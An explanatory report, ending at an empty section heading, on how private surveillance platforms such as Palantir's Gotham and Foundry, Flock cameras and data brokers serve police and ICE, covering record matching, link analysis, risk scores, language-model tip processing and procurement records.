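# Private surveillance platforms and state coercion

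## What are private surveillance platforms, and why are they called dual-use?

Private surveillance platforms are software that companies sell to police forces, immigration agencies and other branches of government for searching large stores of records about people. The records may come from the agency's own files, roadside cameras, phones or commercial databases. Palantir Technologies, an American software company, is the best-known seller. Flock Safety makes cameras that read license plates, and the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also sell files on private individuals. All of these products perform data fusion or supply data for it. Data fusion joins records from separate sources so that an official can search and analyze them together. An agency adopts a platform as a lasting base for its data, searches and applications, whereas it might buy other software for a single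 job.

A guide that Palantir wrote for Los Angeles police, parts of which date from 2016, describes a search step by step. The officer must first fill in a field labeled Search Purpose, but can enter either a case number or a suspect's name, so the stated reason for looking someone up can be just their name. The officer then types the name, selects data sources and runs the search. It returns city police and county sheriff records of crimes, citations and arrests that mention the name. The officer merges the records that seem to concern one person, then uses a command called SearchAround to find people, vehicles and events linked to the merged record. A separate panel searches data from license plate readers, cameras that record passing plates with the time and place. The officer enters a plate, or an address and a radius, and can add a start date, an end date or both.

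Vice's *Revealed*, a news report on the same guide, lists what else a search for a name can bring up if the agency already holds the information: phone numbers, past addresses, bank accounts, relatives, business partners, height and eye color. A patient detective could have requested each item from the office that kept it, but the software makes that slow process unnecessary.

### Four layers of the market

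Collection companies gather the original data about people. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), a University of Michigan overview, reports that Flock Safety has sold nearly 80,000 cameras, and the buyers include malls, hospitals, schools and churches as well as police. Cellebrite sells equipment that copies the contents of a phone. Paragon sells spyware that breaks into a phone remotely, without the owner clicking on anything, and gives access to its encrypted chats.

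Data brokers gather personal records and sell access to them. LexisNexis offers police a product called Accurint, and Thomson Reuters offers a competing product, CLEAR. When the FTC, the US competition and consumer regulator, examined this trade in 2008, it found services that combined criminal, motor vehicle, property and employment records with credit header data, the identifying details at the top of a credit report. Police used them to locate fugitives and to investigate terrorism and drug deals. Having a car or a loan is enough for a person with no police record to appear in such a file.

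Palantir's software integrates and analyzes data. The company developed Gotham through its work with intelligence agencies and police, and lists mugshots, jail records, calls for service, license plate reads and field interview notes among the data that Gotham combines for them. Palantir markets Foundry to businesses that want to manage their own data, but governments buy it too. Fortune has reported that commercial customers use Palantir to detect fraud and study consumers.

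These platforms rely on general cloud and AI services whose makers did not design them for police work, such as servers that anyone can rent and language models that anyone can query. Anthropic's models have reached US government users through Palantir, and according to The Information, Palantir's customers used them to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing whether the company could contractually limit such use.

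The layers describe functions, and a single company may perform several. Flock's cameras feed a database that police in other places can search. Penlink, a contractor to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), scrapes the web and also draws on brokers. The layers also build on one another. ICE agents use ELITE, an application from the integrator Palantir. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group citing press reports, ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and scores how likely the address is to be current. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organization, noted that ELITE's user guide lists among its sources health-department records, immigration files and "CLEAR", which is most likely the data-broker product from Thomson Reuters.

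### How the industry grew

Data brokers preceded the platforms. ChoicePoint began in 1997 as a spinoff from the credit bureau Equifax, and its customers included police and government agencies, according to Information Today. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, official inquiries faulted US agencies for failing to put together what each of them already knew, and demand was strong for software that linked records. In January 2005 ChoicePoint, which sold records, bought i2, a company that made tools for analyzing them. Three years later the parent of LexisNexis agreed to buy ChoicePoint for $4.1 billion. The FTC objected that the two firms made over 80 percent of sales of electronic public records to American police, a market of about $60 million, and it required the buyer to transfer CLEAR to Thomson Reuters. The FTC was concerned with the price and quality police would get, not with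 the people in the records.

Palantir was founded in 2003. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of both PayPal and Palantir, thought that software like PayPal's fraud detection could "reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties", a 2013 quotation that appears on Wikipedia. In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund, was an early investor. The company still says it set out to show that security need not come at the expense of privacy.

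Police later adopted Palantir's software, and by 2011 Los Angeles police were using it to forecast where crime would occur, according to a Justice Department research summary that Medact (2026), a British health charity, cites in its criticism of the company. Palantir replies that it does not support predictive policing, which it defines as predicting whether a person might commit a crime. That definition excludes forecasts about places.

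Palantir's move into immigration also began in 2011, with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch of ICE that pursues smugglers, traffickers and other transnational criminals. For years the company relied on the difference between HSI and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch that arrests and deports people. In 2020 it told Amnesty International that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO because it shared Amnesty's concern about disproportionate enforcement. In April 2025 it took on work for ERO, under a contract for a prototype named ImmigrationOS. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025) reproduces the letters between the two organizations, including Palantir's acknowledgment that the expansion "directly serves ERO's mission". The company explains the change only in general terms, saying that it supports institutions rather than particular administrations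 and does not think withdrawing from contentious work leads to better results.

### Neither a broker nor a collector

Palantir objects to being called a surveillance company. It says it helps customers organize information they can already access. In a statement to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, it denied providing collection tools or being a data miner, data retailer or data broker.

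Much of this is accurate. In the Los Angeles search, the records came from the police and the sheriff, and Palantir sold the software for searching them. Former employees likewise told WIRED, in an article reprinted in Global Community Weekly's *What Does Palantir Actually Do?*, that the company does not buy and resell personal data or keep a single database of everything its clients hold. Palantir (2026), in a letter to EFF, added that each customer's copy of the software is legally, technically and operationally separate. A police force does not see a hospital's records merely because both are clients. These distinctions affect how laws apply. A law against selling personal data would bind LexisNexis but barely affect Palantir, and where data-protection law separates "controllers" from "processors", the customer is the controller, who decides on purposes and access.

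Palantir's defense concerns who owns the records, but EFF objects to combining them. EFF says it never alleged a single database, only that agents can query many databases through one interface, which it says can be "a distinction without a difference" for the agent. The same is true for the person being searched for. A health agency's record of someone's address has no bearing on deportation until somebody matches it with an immigration file, and Palantir acknowledges that it enables ICE to bring in data from other departments, under agreements that permit the use.

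Medact separately argues that suppliers of surveillance tools are responsible for how those tools are used, citing UN principles on business and human rights that Palantir itself invokes. It holds this view while accepting that Palantir is a data processor and that the surveillance may be lawful.

Palantir's own statements do not fully rebut its critics. Its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025) denies selling software "for the purposes of enabling unlawful surveillance", but most of the dispute is about lawful surveillance, which the denial does not cover. In the 2020 stock filing that contrasted Palantir with Google and Facebook, its chief executive, Alex Karp, acknowledged that software which strengthens state surveillance raises serious ethical issues, as paraphrased in the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020). Palantir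 does not gather information itself, but its customers do conduct surveillance with its product if the term includes using records systematically to find and follow people.

### Coercion, misuse and disputed policy

State coercion means a government's use or threat of force, such as arrest, detention, deportation or intimidation. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since it includes arresting a murderer, which few people object to. Misuse means use that violates the law, the contract or the user's stated purpose.

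The simplest misuse is by an individual, such as an officer who looks up a former girlfriend's car and types an invented case number into the purpose field. The department's rules forbid this, and the record of the search can expose the officer if someone reads it.

A whole agency can also break the law. Gibbons-Shapiro writes that local police searched Flock's database for "illegal immigration" in states that bar their police from enforcing immigration law. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias found that Flock had illegally given US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's camera data, and ordered an end to the access. In cases like these, supervisors may want the search themselves, so internal discipline is of little use and a court, a regulator or another government has to step in.

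A government may also use these platforms to carry out a lawful but bitterly disputed policy, such as deporting people with no criminal record. Every search may have a valid reason and every log entry may be in order, so an opponent of the policy will find no misuse to report in the records. Palantir and Amnesty International disagree about whether a vendor should restrain the government in such cases. Palantir wrote that it is "not an oversight authority entrusted with scrutinizing or questioning executive branch actors". Amnesty agreed that contractors do not set policy, but replied that they must still make sure their products do not contribute to abuse.

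The legal status of a surveillance practice can change even if the software does not. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the police data-analysis laws of Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional as written. Hesse has since amended its law, and its police use Palantir's software. In the United States, EFF has asked a federal judge to block the use of data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to find immigrants for deportation. Palantir describes this practice as data sharing under lawful authority. Until the courts settle such a case, the practice's legality remains uncertain.

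### The two senses of dual-use

Dual-use is a technical term in export law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications related to terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European law, similarly defines dual-use items as those that serve both civil and military purposes. These definitions have little bearing on domestic policing, because tracing a lost child and tracking a protester are both civil uses. The European Union (2021) narrowed this gap in a regulation by asking national authorities to weigh the risk that buyers will use cyber-surveillance exports for "internal repression".

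In arguments over Palantir and Flock, "dual-use" usually has its wider sense, meaning that a product can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Palantir acknowledges in its code of conduct that technology "can be used for good or harm". This definition also covers a kitchen knife, so the term is not much help until one applies it to specific cases.

In a missing-person search, an officer enters a name, finds the person's car, checks where cameras last recorded its plate and looks up relatives nearby. The purpose is protective, and the public would be angry if police had these tools and did not use them. But the software will find a woman just as fast when a violent husband reports her missing, and she may have good reason not to be found.

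Police follow the same steps to find someone named in an arrest warrant, but the search ends in coercion. Most people accept this because a judge, outside the platform, decided that the police had grounds to seize that particular person. The platform shortens the search, but it also identifies relatives and associates about whom no judge has made any decision.

A deportation list is a harder case for this idea. Palantir says ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final orders of removal or serious criminal charges, which would make it resemble the warrant case. EFF points to sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and to a leaked user guide with instructions for disabling filters to display every target in a "Special Operations" dataset. If the testimony is right, agents used ELITE to search a neighborhood for people,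 rather than to look up the address of a named person as they would with a warrant.

The evidence for a database of protesters is weaker. Palantir denies any involvement in such a database or knowledge of one. EFF cites an officer who scanned the faces of protesters and observers and threatened to add them to a "nice little database", which shows that the officer made a threat, but not that the database exists. Amnesty points to the arrests of foreign students over pro-Palestinian activism, which followed State Department decisions to revoke their visas. Agents from HSI, a Palantir customer, carried out some of these arrests, including that of Rümeysa Öztürk, a student at Tufts University. But Amnesty did not show that agents used Palantir's software to choose or find the students, and the company denies that its work enables the monitoring of student activists.

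The technical work is nearly the same in all four cases. The cases differ in how a name got onto the starting list and in what the state does once it has found the person. To that extent, dual-use is a fair description of Gotham. The term fits ImmigrationOS badly because ICE ordered that system to select and apprehend people, track departures and speed up removals. Once engineers have configured a product for one mission, the other things its code could do don't matter.

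### Infrastructure or tool

Early on, Palantir promised customers software that would integrate with all "legacy, current, and future systems" and import data in any format. More recently, it has described its products as a "comprehensive infrastructure" for privacy, governance and security. Although this is marketing, the term "infrastructure" fits a real difference between platforms and ordinary tools. A phone-extraction kit does one job on one device, and an agency that dislikes the supplier can buy another. A platform becomes infrastructure as an agency attaches more data sources and applications to it, until so much other work depends on it that leaving is harder than staying.

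ICE has reached that stage. It obtained ImmigrationOS by proposing to modify an existing order for case-management software it had used since 2014. Heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system* reported that ICE reviewed 42 providers in January 2026 and kept Palantir because it judged that the company's systems already take in data from many sources and that a move would be extremely complex and risky. Palantir disputes that its customers are locked in, saying that analysts write in common languages such as Python and can take their code elsewhere with minor changes. That may well be true, but Medact's objection concerns the code of Foundry itself, which customers cannot take with them. ICE's reasoning suggests that the connections to an agency's data matter more than either kind of code when it decides whether to leave.

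This arrangement makes it easy for a system to spread gradually to purposes beyond those the agency bought it for, a process called function creep. ICE first acquired Palantir's software to investigate smugglers and traffickers. When deportation became the priority, ICE already had Palantir under contract and the case system running.

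## How does a platform turn scattered records into a target?

The data connections that kept ICE with Palantir are the first stage of a longer process. Engineers connect an agency's sources and fit their contents to one model of people, places, vehicles and events. Software or an official then decides which records concern the same person, traces links from that person to others, and scores or ranks the results. An officer then receives a dossier, a list or a map. Early mistakes usually remain in the final product because nobody routinely goes back to check for them.

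### Connecting the sources

Foundry, Palantir's data management product, takes in records through connectors, which are ready-made links to databases, cloud storage and business systems. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, an overview meant for AI programs that help customers build on Foundry, lists several kinds of intake. Batch syncs copy data in blocks, streaming syncs copy it as it arrives, and virtual tables let Foundry work with data that stays in another company's system. Engineers then write code called transforms to clean the incoming tables, and Foundry records how it produced each new table. Engineers can also set rules and have processing stop when the data break one. A rule that a column must never be empty, for example, would catch a missing birth date but not an incorrect one.

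FALCON Search and Analysis, a Palantir system that ICE's investigative branch used, took in records from a very wide range of sources. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), described them in an official notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017). Other government systems sent regular updates, and individual users could add material for their own projects, such as internet research, files from a commercial data service, tips from the public or records that agents had seized. The software then indexed every word and string of numbers, with a pointer to the record it came from, so an agent could find a phone number that appeared only once, in somebody else's case. The people on file included victims, witnesses, associates and people who had reported a crime, as well as suspects.

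Some of these records come from offices that do not investigate anyone. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE, and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* draws on documents that the legal group Just Futures Law obtained through a freedom-of-information request. According to those documents, ICE had integrated the government's database of foreign students into FALCON by 2018, so agents could search class schedules and financial sponsors alongside criminal intelligence. DHS did set some limits, and its 2017 notice barred users from uploading Passenger Name Records, the booking data that airlines hold.

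### One model for every record

Connected tables are still hard to search together. One office may label a column "DOB" and another "birth_dt", and a traffic stop record has different fields from a hospital bill. With Palantir's software, engineers map every source to a single model, which the company calls an ontology. Rows become objects, such as a person or a car. Columns become properties, such as a birth date or a color, and relationships become links. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the ontology as a layer on top of an organization's data that connects it to things in the real world. A traffic stop, for instance, could become an event with links to a driver, a vehicle and a street corner.

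Gotham, the product for police and intelligence agencies, sorts these objects into three broad categories: entities, events and documents. A customer with both products can pass Foundry's objects to Gotham through type mapping, which Palantir describes in *Enable Gotham integration through type mapping*. An engineer turns on access for a type of object, chooses its category and decides which properties to include. Foundry automatically maps properties that the customer has already marked as shared between object types, and leaves out the rest by default. Access restrictions carry over with the data. An object needs coordinates to appear on Gotham's map. Once an administrator has enabled type mapping for an ontology, nobody can disable it, although engineers can still withdraw individual object types.

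This technical work involves decisions about people. Somebody must decide whether to link two people named in the same police report, and whether the link's label will distinguish a witness from an accomplice. Somebody must also decide whether an address that a patient gave to a health agency should go in the same "address" property as one from an arrest record. Foundry records where each table came from, so an engineer can trace an address to its source later, but an officer looking at the finished object may have no reason to check.

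### Many databases, one search

A federated search lets software search several sources without copying them into one place. The program sends the same query to each system and gathers the answers on one screen. ICE wanted this from Palantir early on. The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017) quotes a 2013 funding document that lists federated search, mapping and "visual linking" with other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

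A leaked ICE inventory from May 2024 shows more of what an investigator could access. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* counts 115 named systems and services in it, including immigration files, plate-reader records, phone-location data and a travel database with more than one billion airline records. The inventory describes tools that bring results together, but no master database. An investigator can look someone up in Accurint, the LexisNexis product, and import the results into software for mapping and link analysis. In this way, an investigator can get from a phone number to an address, then to a vehicle and its pattern of travel.

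Suppose an agent enters a name and gets back an immigration file, a current phone number and last week's license plate reads. EFF's point about the single interface is that the agent can do the same things next whether those records came from one server or twelve. FALCON users could also submit a batch of queries at once, so they did not have to search for each name separately.

Keeping databases separate still matters, though not to the agent searching them. An agency that keeps its own records can cut off a partner's access, and its corrections will show up in the next federated search, whereas a copy that a user uploaded months ago may keep the old error. Someone who breaks into one system does not get the others. Some of the 115 systems also required separate accounts, unit approval or credentials from another agency, so they were not open to all ICE staff.

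### Deciding which records belong to one person

Once a platform has access to the records, someone has to work out which of them concern the same person, a task called entity resolution. This would be trivial if every file used the same reliable identification number for each person, but names vary in spelling, people move, and clerks make typing errors.

In the Los Angeles police manual, Palantir explains how to merge records by hand. The officer selects several records and opens a panel called the Histogram, which counts how often each value occurs among them. Records that share a name, a birth date and a driver's license number are probably for the same person, according to the manual, which suggests starting with unique numbers such as Social Security numbers. The officer reads the records, selects those that match and clicks Resolve. The new record contains everything in the old ones,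 so if the officer has merged two people's records by mistake, one person's arrests appear in the other's file.

Palantir also sells a more automated version. According to Palantir's *AIP for Entity Resolution*, a product description on a reseller's site, the software first cleans the data, for example by writing company names in a uniform way. It then picks out pairs of records that might match and ignores the rest, since a file of 20 million records contains about 200 trillion possible pairs, too many to compare. A true match missed at this step is not recovered later. Finally, the software compares the records in each candidate pair and gives the pair a probability of being a match. One measure Palantir mentions, the normalized Indel distance, counts the letters one must insert or delete to turn one text into another and adjusts for length. "Mohamed" becomes "Mohammed" with one insertion,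 so the two names score as nearly identical. A person can confirm matches on a separate screen.

Palantir does not explain in that description how comparisons of single fields add up to one probability. The usual way is the Fellegi-Sunter method, named after the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. The US Census Bureau and Britain's Office for National Statistics have used it, according to *Splink*, the British Ministry of Justice's account of its own matching software. For each piece of evidence, the method divides the rate at which two records of the same person would show it by the rate at which records of two different people would show it by chance. It then multiplies the odds that the records match by the result.

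### A worked match

In a hypothetical case, an agency has a record of a wanted man and searches for him in a file of 20 million people, in which he appears exactly once. Before any comparison, each entry has a 1 in 20 million chance of being his. The agency then finds an entry with the same surname and birth date as its record but a different address.

Suppose that surnames match in 90 percent of true pairs, since some people change their names when they marry or have them misspelled, and in 1 percent of unrelated pairs. A matching surname then multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. If birth dates match in 95 percent of true pairs and in one unrelated pair in 25,000, a matching birth date multiplies the odds by 23,750. If addresses differ in 40 percent of true pairs, because people move, and in nearly all unrelated pairs, a different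 address multiplies the odds by about 0.4.

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 20 million | 0.000005% |
| Same surname | 90 | 1 to 222,000 | 0.00045% |
| Same birth date | 23,750 | 1 to 9.4 | 9.7% |
| Different address | 0.4 | 1 to 23 | 4.1% |

The figure is only 4 percent, far lower than most people would guess, because the file is so large. About 200,000 of its 20 million people share the surname by chance, and about eight of those also share the birth date. Surname and birth date therefore can't distinguish the wanted man from these eight strangers, and the address counts slightly against a match.

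One more identifier can settle whether two records describe the same person. Suppose both records also contain the last four digits of a Social Security number, and that these digits agree in 95 percent of true pairs and in one unrelated pair in 10,000. Agreement then multiplies the odds of a match by 9,500, to about 406 to 1, a probability of 99.8 percent. If the digits disagree, the multiplier is about 0.05 and the probability falls to 0.2 percent. Adding one strong identifier to a database may therefore improve matching more than adding many weak ones.

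Software usually takes the base-2 logarithm of each multiplier, called a match weight, and adds these weights instead of multiplying. In the example the weights are about −24.3 for the starting odds, +6.5 for the surname, +14.5 for the birth date and −1.3 for the address, a total of −4.5. According to the British Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a total of 0 means an even chance of a match, and a total of 7 means about a 99 percent chance.

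The arithmetic assumes, as the ministry states openly, that the pieces of evidence are independent. Twins share a birth date, a surname and often an address, so multiplying those factors together can produce near-certainty about the wrong person. The ministry also mentions that clerks may enter January 1 when they do not know the real birth date. Two records with that date are much weaker evidence than 23,750 to 1 implies, and the problem is likely to be worse in files on migrants from countries with poor birth registration. The result also depends on the starting odds. If there is only an even chance that the wanted man is in the file at all, the 4 percent drops to about 2.

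### What happens when matching goes wrong

The same ministry uses this method on real criminal-justice records. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, its software compares court, prison and probation records and treats any pair above a set probability of matching as the same person. Staff use the links to find a defendant's probation record before sentencing. In a pilot in Essex, the software finds the police identification numbers of people on probation, and the ministry sends the numbers to the police daily to check for new arrests.

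Matching is mostly automatic, although in some uses an official chooses from a list of possible matches. The ministry accepts that errors occur and that accuracy may differ between groups, for instance if clerks make more typing errors or leave more fields blank in some people's records. It argues that its software makes fewer errors than the alternatives did, which is plausible because fixed rules tend to miss true matches. But it cannot give a firm error rate, because the human reviewers who label sample pairs cannot be sure whether two records belong to one person, and their labels differ.

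A low threshold for matching records merges some records that belong to different people, and an innocent person may be linked to someone else's warrant. Raising the threshold makes this less likely, but it also leaves more records of the same person unconnected, so an officer may see an old arrest without the later dismissal. An agency that fears missing a fugitive will be tempted to set the threshold low, though the harm falls on the person wrongly linked to the warrant.

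### Following the links

Once an officer has gathered a person's records, they can use link analysis, which treats people, cars, addresses and events as points in a network and follows the connections between them. In the Los Angeles manual's example, an officer searches for a license plate, checks that the records concern the same car, merges them, and uses SearchAround to find everyone linked to the car in city police or county sheriff's reports. That could include the driver, but also a previous owner or a friend who once borrowed the car.

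Palantir's *Explore object relationships*, the documentation for its Vertex tool, lists further options. A user can ask for everything linked to an object, for links between selected objects and others already on the graph, or for the shortest path between two objects. The examples use airports, where a path has an obvious meaning, but a path between two people may mean much less. If everyone in a network had links to 20 others, two steps would reach up to 400 people and three steps up to 8,000. In a large police database, many pairs of strangers will have some path between them, so a path alone is poor evidence that two people have anything to do with each other.

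Detectives look for people who are not suspects because those people may have useful information. A fugitive's sister, for example, may know where he is. DHS listed finding "previously unknown connections" among investigations as one purpose of FALCON. A detective who follows a link, asks a question and drops the lead has done ordinary police work. The harder problem arises if the link stays in the system without its context and the next user treats it as a reason for suspicion.

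### Scores, ranks and rare targets

Platforms use scores to rank long lists of people. Fivecast ONYX and Cobwebs, two products in the leaked ICE inventory, combine public online information with network analysis and risk scoring. Police forecasting programs rank places or people in a similar way. The accuracy of these scores depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

Suppose an agency scores 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. The score flags 90 percent of the targets and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The agency receives a list of about 10,900 names, made up of 900 targets and about 10,000 other people, so only about 8 percent of the flags are correct.

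Flagging all 1,000 targets would raise the share of correct flags only to 9 percent, while cutting the false flags to a tenth of their number would raise it to 47 percent. Choosing a better starting population would help even more. Running the original score on 10,000 people whom investigators had already picked out for good reason, including the same 1,000 targets, would produce 900 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 99 percent of the flags would be correct.

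A vendor can therefore truthfully describe a product as 90 percent accurate at finding targets, while a critic can truthfully say that most of the people it flags are innocent. Neither figure is enough to decide whether the tool is worth having. A person on the list has an 8 percent chance of being a target, some 800 times the chance for a person picked at random. That is useful to an analyst who will check each name, but the list would be a terrible basis for visiting all 10,900 people at home.

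### What a confidence score means

A score given as a percentage or a number out of 100 is a probability only if somebody has calibrated it, so that scores match how often the predictions turn out to be true. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 addresses a score of 80, about 800 of them are current. Without calibration, a score of 80 may mean only that the software ranks the address above one with 70, though people naturally read it as an 80% probability. The Ministry of Justice says that one can only "loosely" interpret its matching score as the likelihood of a match.

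To test whether address scores are calibrated, an agency would have to check a sample of addresses at each score and count how many were right. It would also have to check different groups separately, because the average can hide differences between them. For example, if 1,000 addresses have a score of 80, the 500 belonging to settled families might be right 95 percent of the time, and the 500 belonging to people who move often might be right 65 percent of the time. The average would still be 80 percent, but an officer sent to an address in the second group would be less likely to find the right person than the score implies.

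The public cannot tell whether the address scores in ICE's ELITE application are calibrated. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), a legal analysis of the application, lists its accuracy and exact data sources among the details that remain undisclosed.

Even a perfect address score would show only where someone lives. It wouldn't measure immigration status, so a citizen's address can score 100 and the address of someone with a final deportation order can score 10. US immigration law allows an officer to arrest a person without a warrant if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The legal grounds for an arrest, or for questioning other people in the house, have to come from information other than the score. Using the score to find someone also assumes that the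 earlier matching was right. If there is a 90 percent chance that the file describes the intended person and an independent 80 percent chance that the address is current, the chance of finding that person there is 72 percent.

### The dossier and the map

The officer who acts on the results sees them in a finished form. In the Los Angeles software, a user can generate a report on a person or put a group of people into a folder of what Palantir calls "Virtual Dossiers". The user can also draw a circle, polygon or route on the map and search for whatever lies inside it.

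Maps add their own distortions. Palantir's heatmap shows concentrations of objects, and a slider changes how far each point spreads, so the same points can look like isolated dots or one hot district. People without coordinates in the file do not appear. A neighborhood where many residents have dealt with the police or a public agency can therefore seem to contain more targets than one whose residents have left fewer records. The manual advises officers to read the underlying records, and users can sort data by source. But the software encourages speed, and officers can read a red patch on a map faster than 40 files.

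### What language models add

The process described so far works best with data already sorted into fields, but much of what governments know is in written text, such as tips, interview notes and scanned warrants. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make that text easier to use. ICE officers, for example, receive addresses that a model has extracted from rap sheets and warrants, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS's inventory entry for ELITE.

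Palantir gives Foundry customers access to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Customers can build a chatbot that has access to the objects in their ontology, so that users who have never learned the search tools can ask questions in plain language. The chatbot may make mistakes when it turns a question into a search. "Who visited this house in May?" could mean visitors an officer saw or cars a camera recorded nearby. An officer who builds the query by hand at least knows which data it covers. Customers can also let a model's output change the ontology. A mistaken summary or a misread address could then become a property of a person, and later users might take it for an original record.

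The best-documented example is ICE's tip line. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's published inventory of its AI uses, lists May 2, 2025 as the date the system went into operation and Palantir as the vendor. When a tip arrives through the web form, a language model writes a short summary, which DHS calls a BLUF ("bottom line up front"), and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The summary is always in English, and analysts can press a button to translate the full text of tips in other languages. DHS says the system is meant to help staff find and act on tips in urgent categories faster. The models are commercial, and DHS says they were not trained further on its data. Tips are sorted by category, and the entry describes no numerical ranking.

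The volume of tips suggests why ICE wanted help. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a December notice, ICE expected 515,358 tips a year. ICE's *Supporting Statement A*, which justifies the same collection, estimates that each tip takes 30 minutes of staff time, for a total of 257,679 hours and about $22 million a year. That is the work of roughly 125 full-time employees. Analysts search law enforcement and immigration databases, write up what they find and send the report to the office responsible for the area or type of case. The statement covers the web form and the phone line in detail but does not mention the language model.

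ICE also changed its tip form. Tipsters used to write everything in a single box of up to a thousand characters. The new form has optional fields for a phone number, a vehicle, an immigration file number, an FBI number and a person's release time from custody. ICE says it added fields because more police officers were sending tips. Strong identifiers like these make matching easy. An immigration file number can lead an analyst almost directly to one person, while a name and a rough description might fit hundreds.

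DHS classes the tip system as "not high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the federal test, under which a use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Thirty-five of the department's law enforcement uses met that test in 2025. DHS has a reasonable case for leaving out the tip system, because an analyst still researches the allegation and another office decides what to do. But a tip's category influences how soon it gets attention. A real report of trafficking may wait because it was miscategorized, while a spiteful neighbor's story may reach an analyst sooner, in a summary that is clearer than the original tip. The model summarizes allegations, and nothing in DHS's description suggests that it checks whether they are true.

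DHS lists no error rate for the system, so it is unknown how often the model gets a summary or category wrong. At this volume, a 2 percent error rate in the categories would affect about 10,000 tips a year. Such gaps are common in the department's inventories. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, a review of an earlier edition by the think tank New America, found that only 16 percent of the AI uses DHS had obtained from contractors came with information on how well the models performed.

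## What do procurement records reveal?

American agencies publish few figures on how well these systems work, but they must publish a lot about what they buy. Officials record federal awards in the public Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS). USAspending.gov shows the money committed, and SAM.gov carries notices and written justifications. Commercial sites such as HigherGov copy these records for contractors looking for work. Anyone can use these records to find out who sold what to ICE, when, at what price and against how many competitors, though some entries are misleading.

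### Reading one order

ICE bought ImmigrationOS through an order numbered 70CTD022FR0000170. The first six characters stand for ICE's information technology division, the "22" is the fiscal year, and the "F" marks an order under an existing agreement rather than a standalone contract. That agreement was Palantir's place on a schedule, a catalog of companies and prices that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates for other agencies to buy from.

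ICE placed the order in September 2022 to maintain and improve Investigative Case Management, the system in which HSI agents keep their cases. According to HigherGov, one company bid, and the order was worth up to $95.9 million over five years. By late September 2025, ICE had raised that maximum by 66 percent, to $159.4 million, and had obligated $139.3 million.

The $159.4 million is the ceiling, the most ICE could spend if it used every option in the order. ICE had so far legally committed, or obligated, $139.3 million of that, which left about $20.1 million. Adding the ceiling and the obligations would count the committed money twice. Obligations can also differ from actual payments, though the two should be equal once a contract has closed. American Dragnet, a study of ICE contracts from 2008 to 2021, used obligations because its authors had no access to payment data.

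Most of the increase came from ImmigrationOS. On April 11, 2025, ICE modified the order, which let it add new work without starting a new purchase. It published the notice of the change, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), six days later. The notice's full title ended in "Additional Capabilities", so someone reading only the title would have been unlikely to guess that ICE had bought a deportation system. The text described the deportation tools, gave September 25 as the deadline for a prototype, and named ERO as the office that needed the tools, although the order had been for HSI's software.

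An agency must justify in writing any schedule order it makes without competition. It may argue that the need is urgent, that only one company can do the work, or that the work follows logically from an earlier order that the agency did not restrict to chosen sellers. ICE argued urgency when it ordered ImmigrationOS from Palantir. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, a trade-press account of the justification, puts the initial funding at $30 million for five and a half months. ICE wrote that Palantir's software was already configured for its work and took in the necessary data. The software also had an Authority to Operate, a security approval that can take several months to get.

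These practical points are believable, since a new supplier would have had to build the same connections and pass the same review. The argument for urgency is weaker. ICE based it on violent gangs and cartels, but the tools would also track visa overstays and voluntary departures. ICE also counted any delay in carrying out the president's executive orders as a reason for urgency, a standard that would cover almost anything a new administration wants.

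ICE renewed ImmigrationOS on September 25, the day the prototype was due. Jamison's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (2025) reports that the renewal covered licenses and maintenance for $29.9 million. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support* lists it as modification P000012 of the same order. In April, ICE had said it did not have time to look for another supplier. By September it had a Palantir system that needed Palantir's support, and its stated reason was that only Palantir could do the work.

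The two modifications account for about $60 million of the $63.5 million increase in the ceiling. Federal data list ImmigrationOS as a change to a maintenance order, though press reports sometimes describe it as a separate $30 million contract. Adding the value of that change to the order's new total counts the same money twice.

HigherGov also lists which accounts funded about $38 million of the order. ICE drew 38 percent of that from the Immigration User Fee Account, which arriving travelers pay into, and 13 percent from the fee-funded program for foreign students.

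### The billion-dollar agreement

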